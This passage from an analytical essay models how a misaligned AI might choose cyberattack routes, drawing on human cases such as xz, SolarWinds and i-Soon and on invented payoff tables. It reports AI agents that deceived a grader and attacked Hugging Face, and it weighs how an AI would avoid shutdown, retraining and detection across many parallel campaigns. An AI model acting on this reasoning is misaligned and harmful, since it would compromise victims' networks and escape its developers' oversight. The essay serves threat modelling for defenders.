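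People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. If people did 10–20% of the work overall, the group needed 80–90% less human labour than it would have without AI. This estimate excludes the work of building the system and the price of running Claude. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

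The group used this labour to attack about 30 organisations in parallel, and got into a handful. In the attacks that Anthropic describes, Claude looked for flaws in each organisation's own systems, exploited them and used the credentials it found inside to go further. This is a single campaign, and people chose its strategy, but they used the labour to make more direct attacks rather than to go through a supplier.

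### The example with labour ten times cheaper

The invented espionage group from the first section shows why that might be a sensible choice. The group can enter five organisations directly or compromise one supplier that serves them all. Suppose that all its costs are labour, and that AI makes labour ten times cheaper. Based on the evidence, ten is a reasonable round number for some tasks but probably too high for a whole operation.

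| | Direct entry, all five | Through the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value | 300 | 200 |
| Cost | 50 → 5 | 150 → 15 |
| Chance of detection × detection loss | 50 | 30 |
| Payoff | 200 → 245 | 20 → 155 |

The supplier route gains more from cheaper labour because it takes more work, and the gap between the routes narrows from 180 to 90. But the group still chooses direct entry, and would do so even if labour were free. Direct entry would then be worth 250 and the supplier route 170, because the supplier route is less likely to succeed.

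The supplier attack would become the better choice if it also became likely enough to succeed. With human labour, its chance of success would have to rise from 40% to more than 76%. With labour ten times cheaper, 58% would be enough. An AI might raise the chance of success by studying a supplier's staff more thoroughly or testing its malicious code more carefully, but the same skills would probably help with direct entry. If the chance of getting into each organisation directly rose from 60% to 70%, the supplier attack would need a 68% chance of success.

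Some costs of a supplier attack may not fall at all, because they come from waiting for other people. If AI could do only half the work behind the attack's cost of 150, that cost would fall to 82.5 instead of 15, and the payoff would be 87.5.

### What extra agents cannot speed up

The attack on xz, a free program for compressing files, involved a lot of waiting. On several widely used versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz. Someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in that part that let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

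*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution, a harmless change, to 29 October 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, accepted several more over the following months. In the spring of 2022, people who seem to have existed only as email addresses began complaining that he worked too slowly. When Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems, one of them suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

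Jia Tan then spent another 14 months publishing ordinary releases and taking over more of the project, including its website. The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, and the backdoor lasted 33 days. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) explains that a developer named Andres Freund was running speed tests when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time, and he traced the problem to xz.

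An AI could have written the harmless contributions, run the fake accounts and developed the backdoor in much less time. But Collin gave up control gradually, to someone who had been useful for more than a year. A stranger who sent him a year's worth of changes in one week might have seemed suspicious rather than reliable. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent also used fake identities to press a maintainer, but it did so within days, and a maintainer turned it down. The ERA study's formula leaves out this kind of delay.

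Jia Tan also depended on the organisations that package Linux for users. They add new versions of a program to experimental releases before stable ones. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu to speed this up, but could not make the decision for them. Freund, quoted by TechTarget, observed that the organisations that had adopted the infected versions had mostly put them in pre-release software.

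Speed would have helped near the end. In late February, a developer proposed changing another program in a way that would have cut the connection the backdoor relied on. A few days later, testing tools began reporting errors in the backdoor's code, and Jia Tan didn't publish a corrected version until 9 March. An AI might have fixed the errors within hours, or found them before release, along with the slow logins that led to the backdoor's discovery. So cheap labour could have made the attack more likely to succeed without making it much shorter.

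A plan that takes more than two years also requires an attacker that will still be around to finish it. A state agency can count on lasting that long, but an AI model that expects its developer to replace it within a year may not be able to, unless it can hand the work to a successor.

Customers' update schedules cause shorter delays. Xiao and colleagues write that in Windows fleets that use Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of machines, and a forced restart comes on day 11. That delay slows an attacker who tampers with an update, but it helps one who exploits the flaw that a genuine update would fix. For Firefox, the median time between a fix appearing publicly in the code and reaching users was 19 days, and Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in less than an hour. Slow updates therefore make direct exploitation more attractive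 to an attacker with cheap labour.

### Many suppliers or many direct attacks

Extra agents can't shorten an attack like the one on xz, but they can carry out many such attacks at once. An AI that started one every week would wait 28 months for the first to be ready, but could then expect another each week. It would have about 120 attacks in progress at a time, far more than most human teams could manage. Many would probably fail, and maintainers would become more suspicious after the first discovery, but an attacker with enough attempts can accept a low chance of success in each.

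The same is true of direct attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shortage of skilled people forced attackers to choose between a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on many. With cheap agents, attackers could tailor an attack to each of thousands of organisations and profit even if most attempts failed. If a successful break-in is worth $10,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, one attempt in ten has to succeed for the attacker to break even. At $100 per attempt, one in a hundred is enough. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind criminals who want as much money as possible from any victims they can find.

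The table below extends the invented example to show how close the choice can be. Labour now costs a tenth as much as before, each supplier serves all five organisations, and the attacker launches every attempt at once.

| Plan | Chance of success × value | Cost | Chance of detection × detection loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt at each organisation | 300 | 5 | 50 | 245 |
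| Two direct attempts at each | 420 | 10 | 100 | 310 |
| One supplier | 200 | 15 | 30 | 155 |
| Three suppliers | 392 | 45 | 90 | 257 |

With human labour, attacking three suppliers would lose 148. With cheap labour it is worth 257, which is more than a single direct attempt at each organisation is worth. Two direct attempts at each are worth 310 if the second is as likely to succeed as the first. That assumption may be too optimistic, because a company with no leaked passwords and no unpatched devices is likely to resist both attempts for the same reasons. If two attempts have less than about a 73% chance of getting in, compared with 60% for one, attacking three suppliers is the best plan in the table. The choice depends on whether repeated attacks on one organisation fail together more often than attacks on different suppliers do.

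Few groups of victims share three suppliers that could each let an attacker into all of them. More often, many customers share one supplier, and cheap labour may then make that supplier less attractive to attack. Suppose a human team can manage only 20 break-ins a year, and a supplier has 50 customers, each worth 100. At the original costs, 20 direct break-ins are worth 800 and the supplier attack is worth 1,820. The team chooses the supplier because it can't attack all 50 customers separately. An AI with labour ten times cheaper and no limit on staff could attack them all directly for a payoff of 2,450, compared with 1,955 through the supplier.

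An AI can also reach many organisations without gaining anyone's trust, by finding a new flaw in software they all run. During Irregular's tests, Astra found such a flaw in a widely used database program, and its exploit let an attacker with network access run commands on the database server. This work is almost entirely reading code and testing ideas, which AI has made much cheaper. If cheap labour leads to more one-to-many attacks, I expect many of them to resemble FIN11's attack through Oracle's software rather than the attack on xz.

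### How far labour explains the two patterns

Labour only partly explains why supplier compromise is rarer than direct entry (pattern 2). An AI with plenty of labour would probably attack more suppliers than human groups do, but it could also make many more direct attacks, which don't depend on a maintainer's trust or a release schedule. Abundant labour alone therefore shouldn't change the pattern for an AI that values each victim separately. This prediction is weaker for suppliers already connected to their customers' systems, because an attacker can use those connections without waiting for an update.

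Labour explains much more of why attackers reuse methods that work (pattern 4), at least among criminals who attack large numbers of computers. An AI should still reuse methods to some extent, since building even an easy new exploit is wasted effort while the old one works on the same machines. Copies of an AI can also share a working method quickly, as OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. But human attackers are also slow to replace methods that are losing their value, and an AI would have much less reason to delay. In the market that Allodi studied, sellers typically took six months to introduce a new exploit for the same company's software. Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits before the patches would have reached most users, so blocking an AI's current exploit may gain defenders only a few days.

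## Whether an AI would weigh detection differently

Cheap labour lets an attacker do more, but one with a lot to lose from being detected may still hold back. For people, the consequences of detection range from tools becoming useless to prison. Nobody can arrest an AI, but its developer could shut it down or retrain it, which could affect every copy at once.

### What discovery costs human attackers

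In March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight worked for i-Soon, a company that allegedly broke into email accounts for China's police and intelligence services for $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox. Two were police officers, and the other two allegedly belonged to APT27, a hacking group that sold stolen data. The US government offered rewards of up to $10 million, imposed sanctions on the two alleged APT27 members, and seized web domains and servers. But all 12 defendants were still at large.

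The alleged hacking took place before prosecutors made these charges public, so the case can't show whether the charges changed anyone's behaviour. It does suggest earlier charges had little effect on i-Soon. The United States charged five Chinese military hackers in 2014, and i-Soon's alleged hacking ran from about 2016 to 2023. APT27 may also have kept hacking after March 2025. The Justice Department lists UNC5221 as another name for the group, and Mandiant's report on its 2025 cases describes break-ins by UNC5221. However, security companies don't always use such labels for the same people, and some of those break-ins may have begun before the charges.

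Arrests happen occasionally. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, whom US prosecutors accuse of working for Chinese intelligence on HAFNIUM, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* quotes an FBI official saying the campaign compromised more than 12,700 US organisations. The most serious charges each carry up to 20 years in prison. According to The Record, a security news site, police arrested Xu while he was on holiday in Milan, and he says they have the wrong man. His extradition came almost five years after the last alleged break-in, and his co-defendant remains free. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a US think tank, concluded that charges may deter some individuals from working for particular states, but that arrests had been the exception.

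Exposure also costs a group its tools. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students, used public reports and expert interviews to trace how eight well-known groups reacted when companies or governments exposed them. Seven of the groups worked for states or probably did so:

| Group | What happened to it | What the group did next |
|---|---|---|
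| APT1 (China) | Mandiant's 2013 report | Took 153 days to return to normal activity |
| | US indictment, 2014 | Ceased all recognisable activity |
| APT10 (China) | Report on its Cloud Hopper campaign, 2017 | Stopped for eight to ten weeks |
| | US indictment, 2018 | Disappeared |
| APT33 (Iran) | Several public reports | Carried on with new campaigns |
| APT34 (Iran) | Large leak that identified members | Stopped for eight to ten weeks |
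| APT28 (Russia) | US indictment, 2018 | Stopped for about three months |
| APT29 (Russia) | Many public reports | Showed no clear reaction |
| APT38 (North Korea) | US indictment, 2018 | Carried on with the same kinds of attack |

Exposure badly disrupted APT1 because the group relied on its own malware and had to rebuild it. From about 2014, groups began developing new tools continuously, so exposure disrupted them less. Two groups did disappear, but the students think China probably moved their members and targets to other groups. They also suggest that indictments should deter contractors more than officers, because contractors may want to travel and do business abroad, while officers have to follow orders. However, the students had too few cases to test this.

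Sanctions changed the behaviour of Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group, much more clearly. The United States indicted its leader and sanctioned several members in December 2019. According to *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), by Britain's National Crime Agency, the group then found it harder to get victims to pay, and many members went into hiding and abandoned their online accounts. The group stopped attacking large numbers of victims and concentrated on high-earning organisations. Some members wrote new ransomware, and others switched to other gangs' ransomware, such as LockBit. The agency helped with the original investigation, so it has an interest in calling the result a success, but it acknowledges that the attacks continued.

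For a state, the main consequence of being caught may be diplomatic. After the 2014 indictment, China stopped taking part in a joint working group with the United States on cyber issues. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to hack each other's companies. *Attribution by Indictment* cites reports that Chinese theft of trade secrets fell after 2014 but cautions that the cause is unclear. Officials and researchers at a September 2025 meeting held by the British think tank RUSI thought the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the talks that led to the 2015 agreement. They also noted that Russian intelligence operatives have sometimes received praise at home after the US sanctioned them, which weakens the deterrent.

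These penalties seem to have changed attackers' tools, targets and travel plans more than their willingness to attack. In its 2019 threat report, quoted by Federal Times, the security company CrowdStrike similarly found that state hacking showed "no signs of diminishing" despite the indictments. Most human attackers therefore probably act as if their detection loss is moderate, because the worst penalties are unlikely and take years to arrive.

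### Research on attackers' attitudes to risk

Analysts often assume that criminals take risks and state groups avoid them. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis, 2021) models this assumption and combines the model with tests of real malware. The small test network had an internet-connected camera, an infected router and an attacker's laptop. The malware included ransomware, a keylogger (which records what people type) and a cryptocurrency miner. Each ran 15 times for seven minutes with three detectors running.

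In the model, an attacker chooses the malware with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = (1 − p) × u(v), where u(v) = (1 − e^(−αv)) / α

Here p is the chance of detection, v is the value of a successful attack, and α describes the attacker's attitude to risk. It is positive for a risk-averse attacker and negative for a risk-seeking one. When α is zero, u(v) equals v.

The keylogger escaped detection about 6% of the time and the ransomware about 0.3%. At those odds, a risk-neutral attacker would choose the ransomware only if it were worth at least 23 times as much as the keylogger. Galinkin and colleagues calculate that it would have to be worth more than 64 times as much for a risk-averse attacker (α = 0.04) and a little over 16 times as much for a risk-seeking one (α = −0.04).

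The choice of malware therefore depends heavily on α, but Galinkin and colleagues chose its values themselves and tested no human attackers. In their model, an attacker who is detected loses only the prize. The risk-averse attacker avoids ransomware because a prize 64 times as large isn't 64 times as good to him, not because he fears prison. This makes the model a poor guide to how an attacker who doesn't fear prison would differ.

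Its main result, that risk-seeking attackers gain more utility against a strong defender, also follows largely from the formula. With the fastest version of the ransomware, both kinds of attacker faced the same odds and the same reward, but the formula gave the risk-seeking one 3.67 units of utility and the risk-averse one 2.72. Stealth hardly helped in these tests. When the ransomware contacted its operator every 45 seconds instead of every 2 seconds, the detection rate fell only from 99.958% to 99.956%. Each test lasted seven minutes, so the results can't show whether stealth helps over several months.

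Other researchers have looked for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) notes that little research has examined it in attackers. In the experiment behind *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025), security professionals attacked a simulated company for two days. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) applied two models to 1,583 observations of 29 people in the GAMBiT experiments. The loss aversion model never gave a probability above 50% that the trait was present, but the model for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, did so 237 times. These results reflect the models' confidence and don't establish which trait the participants had.

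None of these participants risked prison. *PsybORG+* (2024) simulates state hackers instead, and its loss-averse attackers scan a network more quietly only because the researchers programmed them to. None of this research measures how much a real attacker would give up to avoid discovery.

### Two arguments about an AI

The argument that an AI would be bolder starts from penalties it can't suffer, such as prison or cancelled holidays. Many instances (separate running copies) of an AI exist only for the length of a task, so one that defenders shut down early may lose only a few hours. If the copies share a goal, losing one could matter as little to the others as losing a server matters to a human gang. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 risked failing their own exercises to help the group.

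An AI might be more cautious about detection than human hackers because its copies run on the same underlying model. After the APT1 indictment, China could move experienced hackers to other groups, but a misaligned AI might have no equivalent option. If a developer discovers that one copy has attacked a network, it has reason to distrust them all, and it can withdraw the model, retrain it or limit what every copy may do. A developer may also have records of what the other copies did, while investigators of a human group rarely have comparable records. Anthropic, for example, could search its transcripts for other cases like the break-ins it had found.

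These arguments concern different losses, and an AI could care about one and not the other. It might be indifferent to the end of any single instance but very concerned about a discovery that prevents all copies from achieving their goal. A rough formula separates the two:

detection loss = value of the lost access + (chance that the discovery leads back to the model × value of what all its copies could still achieve)

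Suppose the access is worth 20 and the copies' future work is worth 4,800 (both numbers are invented). If a discovery has a 10% chance of leading back to the model, the detection loss is 20 + 480 = 500. If the victim is likely to blame a human gang, so that the chance is only 1%, the loss is 68. If the AI expects its developer to replace it next week, the future work may be worth almost nothing, so the loss is close to 20.

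How much an AI would lose from detection also depends on its goal. An AI that expects its successor to pursue the same goal would lose little from shutdown, but it would lose a lot if retraining gave the successor a different goal. Copies running on outside machines, where the developer can't reach them, would also lose less if they were discovered.

The July 2026 attack is consistent with the idea that agents hide mainly from whoever can penalise them. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to deceive a grader that they believed would fail them, yet they left encryption keys behind on Hugging Face's systems, which a human spy might consider careless. They may have left the keys because they had little reason to expect a penalty from Hugging Face, or they may have just been careless. One incident can't settle which explanation is right.

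### A hundred campaigns at once

An AI that runs many campaigns in parallel can be careful in each one and still expect to be discovered. If each campaign independently has a 2% chance of detection, the chance that somebody notices at least one of n campaigns is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Campaigns | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

To run 100 campaigns with the same overall risk as one, the AI would have to cut the chance of detection in each to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

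How much an 87% chance of at least one discovery matters depends on whether one discovery exposes the other campaigns. If the campaigns have nothing in common, defenders find two of the 100 on average and the other 98 continue. If any discovery exposes all of them, there is a 13% chance that all 100 survive and otherwise none do, for an average of 13 survivors. The AI would do better with only 50 campaigns, of which an average of 18 would survive. Beyond 50, each additional campaign lowers the average number of survivors because it increases the risk to all the others.

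Human groups already face this problem. The Justice Department alleges that servers used to hack the US Treasury in late 2024 belonged to an account that Yin Kecheng, one of the two alleged APT27 members, had set up with others. That account and others linked to it had also paid for servers used in other attacks, and the FBI seized all of these servers together. An AI could reduce the risk by using separate accounts and tools for each campaign, but this would take extra work and prevent copies from sharing what they had learned. It also wouldn't help if all the copies ran on their developer's computers and the developer checked the transcripts.

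The campaigns may not be independent either, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose all 100 campaigns use the same tool, defenders have a 2% chance of recognising it, and recognising it would let them find and end every campaign. The chance of any discovery would then be 2% instead of 87%. Defenders would find two campaigns on average in both cases, but an attacker that mainly aims to avoid shutdown might prefer the 2% chance.

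A developer can withdraw a model only once, so each additional campaign adds less to an AI's risk of shutdown. If each campaign independently has a 2% chance of leading to shutdown, the first adds two percentage points to the total risk, but the hundredth adds only about 0.3, because discovery is already likely by then. If each campaign achieves its goal before the shutdown, an AI that has launched many has little reason not to launch another. Such an AI might do nothing for a long time and then attack on a large scale.

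### The example with a higher detection loss

In the invented example from the first section, an attacker can enter five organisations directly or go through the supplier that serves them all. In the table below, only the detection loss changes.

| Detection loss | Direct entry, all five | Through the supplier | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 50 | Direct entry |
| 100 (base case) | 200 | 20 | Direct entry |
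| 500 | 0 | −100 | No gain from attacking |
| 1,200 | −350 | −310 | Wait |

As in the first section, the attacker should enter directly if the detection loss is below 500 and wait if it is above. Greater caution makes the supplier attack relatively more attractive, because it risks detection only once. Each extra point of detection loss takes 0.5 off the payoff of direct entry but only 0.3 off the supplier attack's. But with no detection loss, the supplier attack is worth 200 points less than direct entry, and the two are not equal until the loss reaches 1,000, when both are worth −250.

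This result assumes that waiting has a value of zero. An AI that expects retraining soon may think it will never get another chance. If it values waiting at −400, then at a detection loss of 1,200 its least bad option is to attack the supplier, at −310.

The supplier's high cost also matters. With labour ten times cheaper, as in the previous section, the payoffs before accounting for detection are 295 for direct entry and 185 for the supplier. At a detection loss of 550, both attacks are worth 20. Between 550 and about 617, the supplier is the better choice and still worth attacking. In this narrow range, cheap labour and caution could therefore together change the route, though neither would alone.

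The table also subtracts a separate loss for each direct break-in that defenders discover. This makes sense when the loss is a tool that defenders can now recognize, but not when it is the AI's shutdown, which can happen only once. The chance that defenders discover at least one of the five break-ins is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the AI can lose 500 only once, direct entry is worth about 45 rather than 0, and waiting becomes the better choice only when the loss exceeds about 610.

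Finally, the example doesn't let the attacker take more care. Suppose it can spend an extra 20 on each organisation to cut the chance of detection from 10% to 2%. At a detection loss of 500, entering all five with this extra care is worth 100, so the attacker should take the direct route and hide better rather than wait or change its route. If the detection loss is below 250, the extra care isn't worthwhile.

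### Long, quiet stays

State espionage groups have reasons to stay quiet for long periods (pattern 5) that have nothing to do with punishment. A spy who can read an organisation's email keeps learning new things while the access lasts. According to Mandiant figures cited by Columbia SIPA, APT1 spent an average of 356 days in a network. Discovery would have ended that access even if nobody had charged the group's members.

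Much of the caution human hackers show may simply protect an attack's chance of success. Cyble's *U.S. Indictments Shed Light on i-Soon Tools, Methods* describes i-Soon's rules for sending fraudulent emails. The first rule was "No batch sending", repeated three times, because defenders notice a malicious email more easily when many people receive it. Employees were also supposed to exchange a few messages with the target before including a link. An attacker with no fear of prison would have the same reasons to follow these rules.

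State groups aren't always quiet, however. Federal Times' *Is the US legal system an effective cyber deterrent* (2018) reports that Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, said Russian hackers used to leave a network as soon as they realised they had been noticed, but became much noisier after 2015 and let investigators watch them. Columbia SIPA suggests that publicity can help Russian groups by making their country look powerful. The HAFNIUM attackers weren't very discreet either, since they compromised thousands of computers. The SolarWinds attackers showed more restraint, but fear of discovery is only one possible reason.

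Pattern 5 is therefore an unreliable guide to how an AI would behave. An AI that needs lasting access, and believes that a discovery would lead back to its developer, would have even more reason to be quiet than an i-Soon employee. If hiding mostly takes labour, the AI could probably also supply enough of it. But an AI that wants one set of files might find them in hours and leave, and one that sees little chance of a penalty might not bother to hide. An AI is less likely to share the human hackers' long stays than their quiet, because staying long depends on having a goal that takes a long time to achieve.

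The experiment proposed earlier, which measures how many extra actions an agent will take to avoid detection, could show which of the two arguments about an AI is stronger. Researchers would run it once with a penalty that ends only the agent's own access to later tasks, and once with a penalty that ends every copy's access. The agents would have to believe both penalties are real. Suppose they take 10 extra actions to avoid the first penalty. If they also take about 10 to avoid the second, the case for a bolder AI looks stronger. If they take 100, the threat to all copies matters to them, as the case for a more cautious AI predicts.

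In real networks, the best evidence would be how an AI's other copies react when they learn that defenders have found one of them. APT1 stopped for more than a month after Mandiant exposed it. If the AI's copies carry on as before, they probably don't expect the discovery to harm them much, while a sudden pause or change of tools would suggest they do. But an AI cautious enough to wait leaves no attack to study, so the attacks that investigators find will come disproportionately from bolder AIs.

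## Whether seeking broad control changes the preferred route

Labour and detection affect how an attacker would reach its victims, and its goal determines how many it wants. Most human attackers need something from each organisation they enter, such as a ransom or a set of documents. A misaligned AI might instead value access to as many computers as possible, in which case it would gain little from breaking into organisations one at a time.

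### What spies did with 18,000 possible victims

The SolarWinds attack shows how an attacker's goals can shape the record of human hacking. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers hid a backdoor in ordinary updates to SolarWinds's Orion software, so they could wait to see who installed it before deciding which networks to spy on.

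The attackers wanted very few of the affected customers. The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the FBI and two intelligence bodies, reports that about 18,000 customers were affected. The attackers went further with a "much smaller number", it says, including fewer than ten US government agencies.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the 18,000 is a count of downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company has an interest in reporting a low number, but the security company Netresec also found few targets. It identified 23 targeted organisations from the backdoor's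 internet traffic, though it probably missed some.

Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* explains how the operators sorted their victims. The backdoor first sent them the name of the victim's internal network, then a list of the security programs on the machine. The operators' server could instruct it to keep waiting, stop for good, or open a second connection for receiving their commands. One customer's log from July 2020 shows the backdoor sending the network's name and, an hour later, reporting a security program called Carbon Black. The server kept it waiting for three days and then sent the command to stop.

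The attackers had a reason to give up a working foothold in a company, because every running copy of the backdoor could be noticed, and one discovery could expose all the others. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) infers from the attackers' methods that they considered the backdoor "too valuable to lose". To explore a network, they installed a second implant and started it through an unrelated Windows process, so that a defender who found it would not be led back to SolarWinds. They also prepared a different version of the implant for each machine, with its own file names and server address. In June 2020 they removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' build system, which Microsoft thinks could mean that they had reached enough interesting targets.

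The attackers' caution was reasonable, because discovery by a single victim undid much of what they had built. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* reports that FireEye detected an intrusion into its systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, and a day later CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion products.

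The attackers may have had several reasons for following up on so few customers. Most customers probably had nothing that Russian intelligence wanted. Each follow-up also risked discovery and took skilled people. FireEye, quoted in Janes' *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service*, found that the attacks required "meticulous planning and manual interaction".

The stop instruction helps separate these explanations. A group that was only short of staff could have left unwanted copies waiting and returned to them later. Stopping a copy makes sense if the operators think they are unlikely ever to want that victim and that keeping the access is risky. This is still an inference, because *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) points out that the operators may also have stopped a copy because they had finished with the victim.

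*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes a more recent case that followed the same pattern. In early 2026, a group tampered with the installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program. The group's first implant surveyed each infected machine, and the group sent more advanced malware only to targets of strategic interest. The campaign targeted Russia, Brazil and Turkey, but the follow-up the paper describes was against government and scientific bodies in Belarus and Thailand.

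A simple rule describes this behaviour. An attacker that already has access should follow up on a victim if

value of the victim > work required + (extra chance of discovery × cost of discovery)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the work costs 5, each follow-up adds a 1% chance of discovery, and the attacker would lose 1,000 if discovered. Following up is then worthwhile only if the victim is worth more than 15. A spy agency would follow up on a ministry worth 100 and ignore a company worth 1. If labour were ten times cheaper, the threshold would fall only to 10.5, and the agency would still ignore the company. An attacker with equally cheap labour that would lose only 20 if discovered has a threshold of 0.7, so it should follow up on both.

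### Why an AI might want many networks

The argument that a misaligned AI would seek broad control doesn't require it to want control for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies.

In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would play no more games, and a reason to take more computing power, because that would help it play better. Omohundro predicts that, without very careful design, the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that such a system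 would want to spread its copies out so that losing any one would matter less.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent takes. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. It would have no reason to stop as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

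If this argument holds for hacking, an AI could use thousands of compromised networks for computing power and to store copies of itself beyond its developer's reach. Together, the networks could be valuable to it even if each one is worth very little.

One objection is that AI systems don't have goals of their own. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program has no wish to win, because the goal belongs to the people who wrote it. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2018, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to complete a task that people had set, which shows that an AI can do harm without a goal of its own. But those agents were seeking information about a test, so their attack isn't evidence that an AI would seek broad control.

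The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the reasoning itself. Using decision theory, he found that an imaginary superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. He did not find that it would generally tend to preserve itself or acquire resources. His result weakens the argument but does not refute it, because access to many networks could still appeal to an agent that tends to keep its choices open.

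Bostrom also says that an agent that can't acquire resources easily may not find them worth the effort, and that one with powerful rivals may behave differently. He warns that the thesis predicts which intermediate aims an agent will pursue, but not how it will pursue them. Even if he is right that an AI would want computing power, we still wouldn't know whether it would steal the power through a supplier, exploit a common flaw to get it, or pay for it.

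An AI might also have only one aim, such as a better score on a test. Even an AI with an ambitious goal can focus on only a few targets. If it needs computing power to run copies of a large model, one data centre may be more useful than 10,000 ordinary office networks, because few offices have the specialised chips that such models need.

### Ten thousand customers worth 1 each

The invented example from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 customers instead of five, and access to each is worth 1 to the attacker instead of 100, while the costs, risks and chances of success stay the same. Another route is to exploit a single flaw in software that all 10,000 organisations run themselves. The table assumes that this route has the same cost, reach, risk and chance of success as the supplier attack.

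| Route | Chance of success × value | Cost | Chance of detection × detection loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct entry, per organisation | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 10 | 10 | −19.4 |
| Through the supplier | 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 | 150 | 30 | 3,820 |
| Through one shared flaw | 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 | 150 | 30 | 3,820 |

The attacker loses 19.4 on each organisation it enters individually, so it would never take that route. Attacking a supplier and exploiting a shared flaw are each worth 3,820. A broad goal therefore favours routes that reach many organisations at once, and supply-chain compromise is only one of them.

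The number of organisations matters more here than the total value of the targets. In the next table, that total stays at 10,000 but is spread over more and more organisations.

| Organisations | Value of each | Direct entry, all of them | Either one-to-many route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,980 | 3,820 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 3,820 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −14,000 | 3,820 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −194,000 | 3,820 |

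Direct entry is the better choice when an attacker targets up to 108 organisations. An AI that wants one data centre's computing power is therefore better off attacking that data centre directly, even though it values that power as much as another AI would value 10,000 small networks.

Cheaper labour would not easily make direct entry worthwhile at this scale. Even if labour were free, the attacker would risk a detection loss of 10 to gain 0.6. If the loss is a shutdown that can happen only once, breaking into all 10,000 organisations separately becomes the best plan only when labour is more than about 50 times cheaper.

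An attacker choosing between one-to-many routes should consider mostly how likely each is to work and how many organisations it reaches. With 10,000 customers, one extra percentage point of success is worth 100, while making labour ten times cheaper saves only 135 on either route. A tampered update can stay hidden for a long time. Eckels and colleagues write that the SolarWinds backdoor evaded detection for seven months. But the attacker has to break into the supplier first, and SolarWinds found that the attackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before they tested their code.

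Exploiting a shared flaw avoids that wait, but owners can patch the flaw. Patching doesn't always remove an attacker who is already inside. According to GAO, the hackers in the HAFNIUM attacks on Microsoft's email server installed small programs that kept working after the owners patched the flaws.

Human attackers have long used such routes. In *Attacker Target Selection* (2021), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls that in the early 1990s, attackers planted password-stealing programs on the main network links of internet providers, which carried far more passwords than an ordinary company's network. He sees the same thinking in the attacks on SolarWinds and Kaseya, a software company whose customers were hit by ransomware in 2021. The SolarWinds attackers wanted intelligence and the Kaseya attackers wanted money, but each group got into many organisations through a single company.

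### People who wanted disruption or many small gains

Most of the record of human hacking concerns thieves and spies. If an AI wanted broad control, hackers who wanted to disrupt or control their victims' systems might be a better comparison.

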